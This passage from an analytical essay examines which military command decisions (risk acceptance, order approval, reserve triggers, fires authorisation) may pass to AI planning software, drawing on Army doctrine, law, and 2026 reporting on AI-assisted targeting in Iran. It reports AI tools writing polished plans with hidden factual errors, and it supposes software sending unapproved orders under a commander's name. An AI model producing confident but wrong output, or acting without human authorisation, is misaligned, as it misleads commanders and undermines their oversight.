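| Extremely high | The senior commander, who is a general |

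This table is for running a post, but the procedure behind it also covers combat. ATP 5-19 treats enemy action and accidents together, where the Army traditionally kept them apart, and AR 385-10 requires commanders with a tactical mission to analyse both kinds of danger. The table itself would work badly in a war plan, because any attack in which a soldier's death was likely would rate as extremely high risk and need a general's approval, however small the attack was. It is more practical for the higher commander to set a risk tolerance for each mission.

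The garrison's table is more useful as evidence that people can pass this decision to one another, since civilians accept risk there even though the Army's rules bar civilian employees from exercising command. In an operation, the executive officer takes over the commander's risk responsibilities when the commander is absent, and ATP 5-19 recognises that individual soldiers must sometimes make risk decisions within their orders. Accepting risk clearly falls under the second of the three limits that "nondelegable" can refer to, because people may delegate the decision to other people but not to a machine.

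The part about machines has less explicit support. ATP 5-19 defines a risk decision as one made by "a commander, leader, or individual" about an action that "he or she" will take or direct. That wording covers only people, though the 2021 manual was probably not written with AI in mind. The manual also says that whoever approves a risk should have the authority to decide and the resources to put the controls in place. A planning tool might one day be able to assign engineers to a forest track, but it could not be held responsible if a truck went over the edge.

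### What success is worth in casualties

A numerical example shows the difference between estimating a risk and accepting it. Suppose the staff has two options for taking the bridge. Option A, the main road, has a 0.9 chance of success and 12 expected casualties. Option B, the ford, has a 0.7 chance of success and 4 expected casualties. Expected casualties are the average number the brigade would suffer if it could fight the same battle many times.

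Let V be the value of success, measured as the number of casualties the commander would accept to turn certain failure into certain success. Option A is worth 0.9V − 12, and option B is worth 0.7V − 4. Option A, the road, raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points but adds 8 casualties, so it is better only if 0.2V is greater than 8, which means V must be greater than 40.

Two commanders can agree on every estimate and still disagree about what to do. One who thinks the bridge is worth 60 casualties should choose the road, and one who thinks it is worth 30 should choose the ford. The matrix would not help them decide, because both options would probably kill somebody, so both would rate as extremely high risk.

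An AI model could estimate the four inputs, perhaps better than a staff can. Enough battles would reveal any errors in its estimates, but they could not show whether 40 was too many or too few. V depends on what the bridge is worth to the division and what losses its commander is prepared to accept, so setting it takes judgment rather than prediction. Someone has to answer for that judgment to the division and to the families of the dead.

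Few commanders would want to say such a number aloud, but anyone who accepts these estimates and chooses the road has in effect valued the bridge at more than 40 casualties. Calculating the figure at least shows commanders what they are agreeing to, and a planning tool could easily display it beside each pair of options.

Software can also weigh enemy losses against friendly losses at a rate no commander chose. COA-GPT's scoring treated one enemy unit as equal to one friendly unit, which was harmless in a video game. In a real headquarters, a programmer would have decided how many of the brigade's soldiers an enemy unit was worth.

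The averages also don't show how much casualties could vary. Twelve expected casualties might mean about 12 every time, or it might mean 4 nine times out of ten and 84 the tenth time, which is well over half of an infantry company. A commander with no reserve might accept the first and refuse the second. The figure also counts a broken leg and a death as one casualty each, and it doesn't include civilians, whom ATP 5-19 requires planners to consider.

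### Setting the rate in advance

If the commander only has to supply V, they could do so before the battle. The order might state that the bridge is worth 50 casualties, and software could then choose between options at any hour. At that value, the road scores 33 and the ford 31, so the software would pick the road. The commander would still be accountable because they set the value, and the software would choose more consistently than an officer who had not slept for two days.

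Existing practice partly supports this argument. A risk tolerance is already a limit that a commander sets in advance for others to apply. AR 385-10 gives a more specific example in its rules for carrying troops in Army aircraft with the seats removed, which makes a crash or hard landing more dangerous. When the aircraft is going to land and let the troops out, as in an air assault, the first general in the passengers' chain of command has to accept the added risk. The general must do so case by case for training, but may accept the risk in advance for overseas contingency operations, though only for a specific period. The aviation unit still goes through its own approval process for the mission.

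The Army lets a commander accept a risk before knowing exactly when it will arise. But the hazard in this case is narrow, familiar, and more stable than the value of a bridge. The approval also expires, and people apply it.

Suppose a neighbouring brigade captures another crossing at noon. The division now has another way over the river, so the first bridge is worth perhaps 10 casualties. At that rate, the road scores −3 and the ford 3, so the brigade should switch to the ford. If the bridge were worth 5 casualties, both options would score below zero and the brigade should not attack. Software that still used the morning's rate of 50 would send two battalions down the road. ADP 6-0 warns that a risk that was acceptable in one context may be "untenable" in another.

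The commander could write exceptions into the rule for many foreseeable changes, such as another brigade's success. After a change that nobody foresaw, however, the software would keep using the old rate unless a person stopped it.

Separate decisions can also add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 gives the example of a small force guarding a less important area. Higher headquarters keeps taking parts of the force to help elsewhere, until it can no longer do its job. Each transfer may look minor and be unrelated to the last.

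A numerical rule could make this worse. Suppose a battalion guarding the brigade's flank has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and software may approve any transfer that lowers the chance by no more than five percentage points. The software approves moving an engineer platoon to the ford and some anti-tank missiles to the road, then approves four more transfers. If each lowers the chance by the full five points, the battalion's chance of holding falls to 65 per cent, although every transfer was within the limit. A commander asked to accept a 30-point drop all at once would probably have refused.

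Software would keep a running total of risk more reliably than a busy operations officer, and it could greatly help commanders keep reviewing cumulative risk, as FM 3-0 already tells them to do. But somebody first has to notice that the decisions are connected. ADP 6-0 says that a subordinate who feels the effects may understand the danger before the commander does, and that the higher commander is unlikely to know when the unit has reached its limit without a continuous conversation with that subordinate. If software approved the transfers automatically, the battalion commander would have fewer chances to say that the flank was getting thin.

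The rule also depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. If they are well calibrated, attacks given a 0.9 chance of success should succeed about nine times in ten. Checking this requires results from many similar attacks, and no brigade fights enough of them. A simulation can supply thousands, but simulated attacks test the estimates only against the simulation's own assumptions.

There is little direct evidence on AI, and what there is is not encouraging. The AI errors at Fort Polk were in time and distance, not probability, but such errors can affect estimates of probability. The chance of taking the bridge depends on whether a battalion gets there before the enemy's reinforcements, so an error of one hour could ruin the estimate.

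Small errors matter because the choice is close. If the true chance of success on the road is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the road is preferable only if success is worth more than 80 casualties. Software that valued success at 50 casualties and used the 0.9 estimate would choose the road when it should have chosen the ford.

Poor calibration is a reason not to let any fixed rule turn estimates directly into action. A commander who hears "0.9" can ask what the estimate is based on and learn that the plan allows forty minutes for a march that took two hours in rehearsal. Officers' estimates may be no better calibrated than an AI's, so poor calibration is not a reason to prefer them.

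A rate or limit set in advance is safer when used as an alarm. Software could watch the estimates and alert the commander when expected losses pass a stated figure, much as ATP 5-19 requires a subordinate to pass a decision up when the risk exceeds the tolerance. A false alarm would do little more than wake the commander. The alarm would fail if the software underestimated losses, so the staff would have to keep watching too.

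### Dak To

Safe distances for air strikes are another limit set in advance. They specify how far friendly troops should be from the target, and they usually save lives. ADP 6-0 describes a case from the battle of Dak To in Vietnam in which keeping to them would probably have meant losing a company.

On 12 June 1966, a force that Americans estimated at a battalion surrounded Captain William Carpenter's company of the 101st Airborne Division and was about to overrun it. No other company could reach him in time, and the only aircraft available carried napalm. Carpenter reportedly asked for the strike "right on top of us". He later said privately that he had told the air controller to aim at the smoke marking his company's position, expecting the napalm to splash forward and hurt more of the enemy than of his own men. The strike broke the attack, and another company linked up with his a day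 later.

Carpenter knew that a strike at the usual distance would not stop the attack. A program that treated the safe distance as an absolute limit would have ruled out the strike that saved his company. A better program might have weighed the danger of the napalm against the near certainty of destruction and recommended the same strike, so the case doesn't prove that software could never make such a judgment. Doctrine writers also had good reason to choose an example that ended well, and the strike could have killed much of the company. Who may authorise a strike is a separate matter, but the risk to the company was Carpenter's to accept, and he was on the ground with the men the napalm could have killed.

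## Approving orders and authorising action

After a commander chooses a plan and accepts its risk, units still need an order before they move. The three captains from the 101st Airborne would let only people sign orders and authorise fires. Army practice already allows other officers to do much of both, so barring software from these acts does not mean that the commander has to perform them personally.

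### From draft to acknowledgement

The staff first checks that each annex of the draft order agrees with the main text, for example that the artillery annex gives priority to the right battalion. They then check the whole order against those of the division and the neighbouring brigades. AI tools should be good at this work, where a tired captain can easily miss a mismatched phase line on page 140. But a consistency check cannot catch an error that is repeated throughout the order.

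The commander then reviews and approves the order, unless they have delegated that authority, as doctrine allows. Commanders normally sign only the base order, but they should review the annexes before signing. The annexes make up most of an order's length, so staff are likely to use more machine-written text there than in the part the commander signs.

A staff officer may sign for the commander if the commander has given that officer the authority, either for a single order or, through the unit's standing procedures, for a class of orders. The officer adds the words "For the Commander", and the order is still the commander's. A brigade commander might sign the base order and let the operations officer sign later changes to timings and routes. An officer who signs without this authority cannot commit the brigade, although the battalions may not be able to tell that the signature is unauthorised.

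Authentication confirms that an order is genuine. An order the commander has signed needs no further authentication. If the commander has not signed, a staff officer authenticates the order by signing under the heading "Official", and the commander's name still appears at the end. The US Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) replaced the appendix of order formats in FM 6-0, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

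An electronic signature can show which officer's credentials signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the officer read it. Over the radio, operators check each other's identity with challenge-and-reply codes. A familiar voice used to be a useful extra check, but software can now imitate a colonel's voice from a short recording.

Finally, the headquarters issues the order, and each battalion acknowledges it. Acknowledgement proves only that the order arrived, so commanders also ask subordinates to explain the plan back to them to check that they understood it. Software can send an approved order, record who has acknowledged it and remind any battalion that has not replied, without making any decisions.

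### What makes an order binding

US military law doesn't require an order to be signed, though a signature is evidence of one. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the form of an order and how it reaches a soldier don't matter as long as the soldier can understand it, so an order that a brigade commander shouts across a road binds a battalion commander as much as a signed one.

A lawful order must come from someone with authority to give it and relate to a military duty. It may not direct a crime or override the recipient's legal rights. Soldiers can generally infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they refuse it at their own risk. This inference does not apply to a plainly illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners. A soldier who carries out such an order cannot use it as a defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful.

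Three articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice deal with disobedience. Article 90 covers wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, for which the maximum punishment in wartime is death. Article 91 covers orders from warrant officers and noncommissioned officers. Article 92 covers general orders and regulations, along with any other lawful order "issued by a member of the armed forces" that the accused knew about and had a duty to obey.

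Under that wording, a message sent by AI software appears to be an order only if a member of the armed forces issued it. Suppose a battalion receives a correctly formatted message telling it to move to a crossroads at once. If the brigade commander approved the text and the software only transmitted it, the message is the commander's order. If the software wrote and sent the message without anyone's approval, it does not appear to be an order, because no member of the armed forces issued it. The brigade commander could still adopt it afterwards, which would make it an order from then on.

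A battalion commander who disregarded the unapproved message would probably not be guilty of disobedience. But if the message also reported enemy tanks two miles away, ignoring it could be dereliction of duty, which Article 92 also punishes. These are interpretations of rules that Congress and the President wrote with people in mind, and no court seems to have applied them to software.

In practice, the battalion would probably move, because the message has the commander's name on it and nothing in the text shows whether anyone approved it. The message's lack of legal force would matter at an inquiry, but only after the battalion had reached the crossroads. A headquarters cannot count on subordinates to spot unapproved messages, so it has to stop such messages from leaving under the commander's name.

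### Execution and adjustment decisions

In The Lightning Press' *ADP 5-0, The Operations Process (July 2019)*, execution includes putting a plan into action and adjusting it as the situation changes. Several people share authority for this. The commander often leaves the main command post to see the fighting, the executive officer runs the staff, and a duty officer follows events overnight. Battalion commanders make their own decisions within the commander's intent.

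The Army's ADP 5-0 distinguishes two kinds of decision in this phase. An execution decision implements an action already in the order, in circumstances the planners anticipated. An adjustment decision changes the order to respond to an opportunity or threat they did not anticipate.

In a hypothetical example, a brigade defends a wide valley with one battalion on the northern road, another on the southern road and a third in reserve behind them. The staff expects the main attack in the north, so the order provides that if at least 20 enemy tanks cross a certain stream there, the reserve will counterattack into their flank from a nearby hill.

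At ten past nine, scouts count 24 tanks crossing the stream. The operations officer confirms the report and calls the commander, who orders the reserve to counterattack. This is an execution decision. The battalions have rehearsed the counterattack, the artillery has its targets, and the staff only has to send a short order. The commander could have authorised the executive officer to give the order, but commanders normally decide for themselves when to commit the reserve. Army plans are supposed to specify which decisions the commander will make personally. These decisions depend on the operation, and in a tense peacekeeping mission they might include the exact position of a single platoon.

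Now suppose the enemy sends those tanks down the southern road, where the plan provided only for patrols. The reserve could go south, but then nothing would stand behind the northern battalion, and the artillery would have to switch its priority. The order doesn't cover this, so the commander has to make an adjustment decision.

The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* sets out the method that Army staffs commonly use. They compare the situation with the order, determine what decision is needed, develop an option, check it and carry it out. To save time, they do not set formal criteria or compare several courses of action. They look for a timely answer within the commander's intent rather than the best one.

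In the valley, the operations cell might recommend sending the reserve south, or ask the commander for guidance. Once the commander has described the new option, the cell checks that the reserve can get there in time and works out who covers the north. The executive officer then recommends the option to the commander or, if the commander has delegated that authority, puts it into effect. The change goes out as a fragmentary order, a short order that amends the existing one.

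The staff may make the execution decisions that the commander has delegated, and the executive officer may sometimes launch an adjustment. But under the procedure The Lightning Press describes, the commander has normally helped shape the new option by then. An AI tool could help check that option, for instance by recalculating fuel and march times. It should not supply the only option the commander sees, because the procedure has no stage for comparing options, where someone might notice a better one.

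Whether a situation calls for an execution decision or an adjustment decision also depends on how much the staff planned for. If the staff had prepared a branch for an attack in the south, the same tanks on the same road would have called for an execution decision. The Company Leader's *Commander’s Decisions* (2020), which draws on battles at the Army's National Training Center in California, describes commanders who save time by directing a single course of action against one expected enemy plan. When the enemy does something else, they have to make a hasty adjustment decision, often while already in contact. The article recommends planning branches early, which the centre's resident opposing force does with considerable success.

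AI could write those branches quickly, which would be useful, but it would also shift authority in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose a commander lets the staff make all execution decisions in a plan with three branches. If a tool then adds fifty more, the staff gains authority over fifty situations the commander may never have considered. A safer delegation would name each branch it covers.

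### "If the enemy crosses this line"

The instruction about the stream is a pre-approved trigger. The commander decides in advance what should happen and when, and someone else judges whether the moment has come. Armies have good reason to do this, since the commander may be asleep, out of contact or dead when the tanks appear.

Planners record such triggers in a decision support matrix, and the US Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) includes an example. According to The Company Leader, task force command posts displayed or referred to their planned decision points in fewer than 10 per cent of battles at the National Training Center. Software that watched for the trigger conditions and alerted the duty officer would fix this common failure, but letting the same software send the order would be a much bigger step.

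The legal difference is smaller than it might seem, because the commander has already ordered the counterattack, subject to a condition. When the tanks cross and software notifies the reserve, the message is arguably just a report that the commander's order has taken effect. But this holds only if the condition has been met as the commander meant it. If the software counts 20 tractors as tanks, the reserve is moving without an order, because the commander's condition has not been met.

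A duty officer could make that mistake too, but an officer who sees 20 vehicles where there should be no road can ask the scouts, or may remember that the reserve is refuelling. "Cross the stream" also depends on unwritten assumptions, such as that the tanks are attacking rather than surrendering and that the south is still quiet. An officer who attended the planning knows these assumptions, but software applies them only if somebody included them.

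The enemy may also work out the trigger. They could drive twenty cheap decoys across the stream to draw the reserve north shortly before attacking in the south. Officers fall for feints too, but an officer who has been fooled once will be suspicious the next time, while the same feint can keep triggering a fixed rule until someone changes it.

Errors also accumulate when software checks constantly. If the brigade holds the valley for three days and the software tests the condition every minute, it makes 4,320 checks. If it wrongly reports an attack in one check out of every 1,000, and the errors are independent, it would make about four false reports in that time. The first would commit the reserve by mistake and could leave the brigade without one. Requiring several sensors to agree would reduce the number of false reports, unless the same decoys could fool them all.

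The case for automation is speed. Suppose the enemy needs 40 minutes to get from the stream to the crossroads behind the brigade. To stop the enemy there, the reserve needs 10 minutes to get ready and 15 to move. The scouts' report, the duty officer's check and the call to the commander take another 12 minutes.

| Who acts | Reserve in position after | Minutes to spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People check and decide, then the reserve gets ready and moves | 37 minutes | 3 |
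| Software commits the reserve at once | 25 minutes | 15 |
| Software tells the reserve to get ready while people check and decide | 27 minutes | 13 |

Three minutes is an uncomfortable margin, and software could help a good deal, almost entirely by starting the reserve's preparations. In the last row, the crews start their engines at once, the commander decides after 12 minutes, and the reserve arrives only two minutes later than it would under full automation. A false alarm then wastes some fuel and sleep instead of committing the brigade's only reserve. The commander would have to authorise this alert in advance as well, but it is easy to reverse.

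The brigade could also gain time without software by choosing a line further forward. If the tanks travel at 12 kilometres an hour, a line 2.4 kilometres beyond the stream would gain 12 minutes. The commander would have to decide earlier, with less evidence about where the main attack was going. But automating the decision at the stream would not provide the missing evidence either.

Full automation makes more sense when waiting for a human decision would lose the battle and a mistake would do little damage. Committing a brigade's reserve rarely meets the second condition. If jamming might cut off the headquarters, the commander can delegate the decision to the reserve battalion's commander, who can check the situation through binoculars before moving.

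### Who may authorise fires

Approving an order that contains an artillery plan does not authorise every shot in it. Somebody still has to decide, usually hours later, whether a particular target may be hit at that moment. The commander normally holds that authority for the unit's own weapons. Rules of engagement from higher headquarters limit it, and higher commanders may reserve the authority over certain targets or weapons for themselves.

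A brigade commander cannot personally approve every artillery mission, so commanders delegate approval. Their staffs set out in advance which kinds of target to attack, when and with what, in a table called an attack guidance matrix. The guidance might let the fires cell engage enemy rocket launchers as soon as anyone finds them, but require the commander's decision for any target within 500 metres of a town. When the guidance already permits a strike, an observer requests it, the fires cell checks that it would not endanger friendly troops or protected sites, and a battery fires. Soldiers also keep the right to defend themselves without asking permission.

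Officers therefore routinely delegate the authorisation of fires. The captains' claim that it is "nondelegable to machines" is less clear than their article suggests. Navy ships carry a gun system called Phalanx, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive systems of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

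The exception is narrow. It applies because an incoming missile leaves seconds to react and contains no people, and because the system covers a small area around the ship and the crew can switch it off. None of these conditions holds for a strike on a rocket launcher parked beside a farmhouse. The captains' rule is sound for nearly every target in a brigade's planning, which was their subject, but it isn't true of all fires.

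### What the law asks of those who plan attacks

Article 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes planners as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack has to stop.

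The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual states that the rules on attacks place obligations on persons, not weapons. When a tool recommends a target, the legal duty to verify it therefore falls on the officers who use the recommendation.

In a brigade, responsibility for an attack therefore begins well before the commander approves it. A plans officer who puts a building on the target list is planning an attack, and so is an intelligence officer who describes the building as a headquarters. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) discusses the duty to verify in AI-supported targeting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) identifies three decisions that militaries are bringing AI into: whom to target, what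 force to use, and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. These correspond closely to the three duties Article 57 places on planners before an attack.

Software can help establish the facts needed to verify a target and choose a weapon, such as the date of a photograph or the likely reach of a blast. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage also requires someone to decide how much the advantage is worth. The duty to stop an attack makes approving it in advance even harder. If a commander approves fire on a bridge in the morning and refugees are crossing it at noon, somebody has to be watching and able to call off the strike.

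### The September hearing and the Iran campaign

These duties became publicly disputed in 2026 because of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The commission can examine issues but cannot write legislation.

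The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers military AI in general, including the erosion of "meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions", and does not mention Iran. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none represented the Defense Department.

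Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to ensure control. AI now does more of the identifying and recommending of targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The witnesses' concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so it would also apply to software that only supplies a list for an officer to approve.

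The US military's use of AI in the campaign is well established. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the operation proved the Maven targeting system worked at scale. He said the number of users had quadrupled and daily AI data consumption had risen eightfold. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Pentagon data, there were 13,000 strikes in total over 38 days.

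A strike also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the New York Times reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. As of June, the Pentagon had not released the investigation. Amnesty International USA reported that a Senate committee had voted to limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released it.

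Nobody has publicly established that AI selected the school, and Chatham House noted in March that there was no confirmation either way. According to Common Dreams, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Outdated data could just as easily have misled an analyst using a paper map, so the preliminary finding doesn't establish AI's role in the strike.

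Critics go beyond these facts to draw legal conclusions. Human Rights Watch argues that the use of old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Amnesty International USA alleges a grave breach of the law of war. Both organisations study such strikes, but no court has ruled on their claims. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues more broadly that habitual use of these systems can make civilian harm seem normal.

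Others dispute that people approved strikes in seconds. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting. The published totals don't show which side is right. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would be alarming if one officer had to review them all. If 50 teams shared the work around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The number of reviewers and what they checked would be much more informative than the number of targets.

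Officials have mostly answered that humans make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a video statement carried by Newswav that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Amnesty International USA quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, making a similar argument that the school strike did not breach the company's limits, whether or not Claude was involved, because "a human made that final call, not Claude."

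That may well be right as a reading of the company's rules. But it does not settle whether the people who planned the attack did everything feasible to verify the target, as the law of war requires. A human could make the final decision to strike a school without anyone having checked how old the data was. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. That distinction is useful, but software that only supports the kill chain can still put a school on the target list.

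Investigators also need records, which they may not have. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths, and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. If a headquarters cannot determine afterwards what its software contributed, it has no way to establish whether an officer checked that contribution.

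Congress may extend its controls to planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes language from a House Armed Services subcommittee that covers software for operational planning and target development as well as for recommending attacks. This language would cover tools like those the brigade used at Fort Polk, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that important gaps in civilian protection remain despite the steps members of Congress are taking.

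### What officers may take over, and what software may

The law and doctrine on orders and fires support a division along these lines.

| Act | Another officer | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve an operation order | Yes, if the commander delegates it | No |
| Sign "for the commander" or authenticate | Yes, with authority | No |
| Transmit an approved order and track acknowledgements | Yes | Yes |
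| Make an execution decision | Yes, for the branches the commander names | Report that the condition is met, and start preparations that are easy to reverse |
| Make an adjustment decision | Yes, within the intent and any delegated authority | Draft and check options only |
| Authorise fires | Yes, within the rules of engagement and attack guidance | Only against incoming missiles and similar threats, within limits a person has set |
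| Decide who may do any of these, and within what limits | No | No |

The commander cannot delegate the decision in the last row. An executive officer may approve an order, commit the reserve or clear an artillery mission in the commander's name, but cannot decide how far that authority extends. "Signing orders", the captains' phrase, is therefore the wrong task to reserve, because another officer can sign as long as a person with authority has approved the order's contents.

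The restrictions on software don't all have the same basis. Article 92 and the Army's rules on who may command give a fairly firm reason why software cannot approve an order. The law of war gives a firm reason why people must verify targets. But no rule clearly prohibits a commander from letting software commit a reserve when tanks cross a stream. The objection there is practical, because a mistake would be serious and other methods can save most of the same time. A headquarters might sensibly let software start a smaller action, such as moving a drone to look at the crossing.

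Army Cyber Command decides such cases one at a time. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that soldiers watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that all the work still had a human in the loop, even though an agent could do in two days what had taken a support officer six months. A brigade could use the same approach during training, but permission to act on a trigger should also expire when the commander changes the plan, because the commander agreed to it only as part of the old plan.

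## When the commander's approval becomes a formality

A commander can sign every order, choose every course of action and accept every risk, yet still decide very little. The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 warns commanders that they "cannot simply approve staff products produced without their input". The same passage also warns that commanders who try to make every decision themselves deprive their staffs of experience, and it advises commanders to take part where their limited time makes the most difference.

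The rule concerns what the commander contributes, so a commander who gave no guidance has not followed it, even if he or she reads every page of the order. A commander who gave clear guidance in the morning and skims the order at night has at least partly followed it.

Suppose a division's order reaches a brigade at six in the morning. By seven, an AI tool has produced a task list, a draft mission statement and an outline plan. The outline reads well, so officers correct its wording more than its content. It is also the only plan they have, so their discussion stays close to it. By evening the order is 150 pages long and the commander has an hour to read it, or 24 seconds a page. The plan allows too little time for a march, but the captain who might once have noticed this has not worked out a march by hand for two years. The commander asks two questions, gets sensible answers and signs. The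 commander still has the same authority, but most of the plan's content came from the tool's first hour of work.

The evidence for the different parts of this story is uneven, and some of the best of it points the other way.

### Errors in clean prose

In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains from the 101st Airborne call the most dangerous failure they saw "hidden confidence". Their tools sometimes wrote polished text in the correct style that contained unmarked factual errors. These included wrong unit designations, reversed phase lines, invented control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units) and timings off by 30 to 60 minutes.

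Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A battalion told to report at a checkpoint that does not exist will look for it on the map and then ask. Two battalions may discover a wrong unit designation when they compare their orders and find that a task was assigned to both of them or to neither.

Reversed phase lines are worse. Suppose the guns are shelling the ground between two lines and should stop when a company crosses the nearer one. If the order swaps the lines' names, the guns will keep firing until the company reports crossing the farther line, and by then it will have walked through the shelling. A wrong timing is the hardest error to spot, because "0300" looks as plausible on the page as "0400", and somebody has to redo the calculation to catch it.

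The section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated, which the captains credit to training and discipline. But the captains do not say how many errors the tools made, or how many a staff working by hand would have made. A headquarters can list only the errors it found, and one that got through might have looked like ordinary confusion in the field.

Other tools have done better. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the team running the Air Force's DASH 3 trial observed no hallucinations (invented content that a model presents as fact). In other recent Air Force tests, planning algorithms had made subtle errors. The DASH 3 tools worked on a narrower problem than a brigade order, so the result may not apply to brigade planning.

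A low error rate makes careless approval harder to detect. An officer who approved every option from the best DASH 3 machine without reviewing it would be right 97 times in 100, so an observer would struggle to tell that officer from a careful one.

### A link-up that fails by an hour

A hypothetical night march shows how one wrong timing can get through a whole headquarters. An infantry battalion must leave at midnight and walk 12 kilometres along a forest track to a road junction. Engineers and anti-tank teams will drive there separately and join it in blocking the road before enemy tanks arrive at 0500. The AI tool assumes a pace of 4 kilometres an hour, reasonable on a road by day, and sets the link-up for 0300. On this track at night the battalion manages only 3 kilometres an hour, so it will arrive at 0400.

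The tool puts 0300 in the timeline, and the other documents take their times from there. The synchronisation matrix has the engineers leave at 0220 for a forty-minute drive. The artillery annex has the guns shell an enemy outpost near the junction until 0250, then stop to avoid hitting the arriving infantry. A consistency check finds nothing wrong, because every document is based on the same wrong hour. The commander reads a consistent order and approves it.

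The battalion's own AI tool extracts the deadlines from the brigade's order and lists 0300 as a requirement. The battalion's staff then plan backwards from that time instead of asking whether they can meet it.

At 0300 the engineers reach the junction and find nobody there. The soldiers at the outpost recover from the shelling and start firing at the engineers' trucks, and the engineers pull back. When the infantry come out of the forest at 0400, they have no mines or anti-tank missiles, and they have an hour to find some. If the engineers had stayed, they might have mistaken the infantry for the enemy and fired on them.

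Anyone who knew the track could have caught the mistake by dividing 12 by 3. The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 also tells planners to include time tolerances for the delays that always occur. A 30-minute allowance would have covered the smallest timing errors from Fort Polk, though not this one. A rehearsal in which the battalion commander talked through the march hour by hour would probably have exposed the mistake. The brigade commander could also have exposed it by asking how the staff knew the infantry would be there at three, which takes less time than reading two more pages.

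A link-up can succeed despite a bad plan if the two forces can talk to each other, which columns under radio silence cannot do. In an example from ADP 6-0, in the spring of 1945 the American VII Corps under Major General J. Lawton Collins was supposed to meet the Ninth Army at Paderborn to complete the encirclement of the Ruhr. When German resistance held up his corps, Collins contacted the Ninth Army's commander and suggested another place. They agreed on the village of Lippstadt, and their forces met there on 1 April.

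### "The machine said it was okay"

The link-up failed because nobody noticed the error, but a tool's plan can still influence officers who do notice one, as it did in a war game at the US Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the game, held on 18 July 2025 during a course for theatre army staff officers and centred on US Army Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

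After seeing earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it. Its plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, which the players realised about thirty minutes into the game. One player defended the plan anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

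They see two habits here. Anchoring is staying too close to the first figure or proposal one sees. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The player's defence was especially weak because Donovan had produced the plan. At most, one output from the tool supported another, which gave the team no independent reason to trust the plan.

In an earlier exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in their basic course drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The lead facilitator noticed that Taiwan was missing from the scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's output. Such gaps are a practical problem for a commander, because checking what a draft says does not reveal what it leaves out. In this case, though, the students did not simply accept the tool's first recommendation, and settled on a far less aggressive policy.

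The evidence is anecdotal, as Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge. The best-known line came from one player on one team. No other team received the same flawed plan from a respected colonel for comparison, and players might have clung to that plan just as firmly. The model was also more than a year old at the time and is far behind those of late 2026. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, criticise Donovan for weak computation and geospatial reasoning. A current model might well have respected the resource limits, but a better model would not necessarily break the player's habit and could easily strengthen it.

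### What the experiments found

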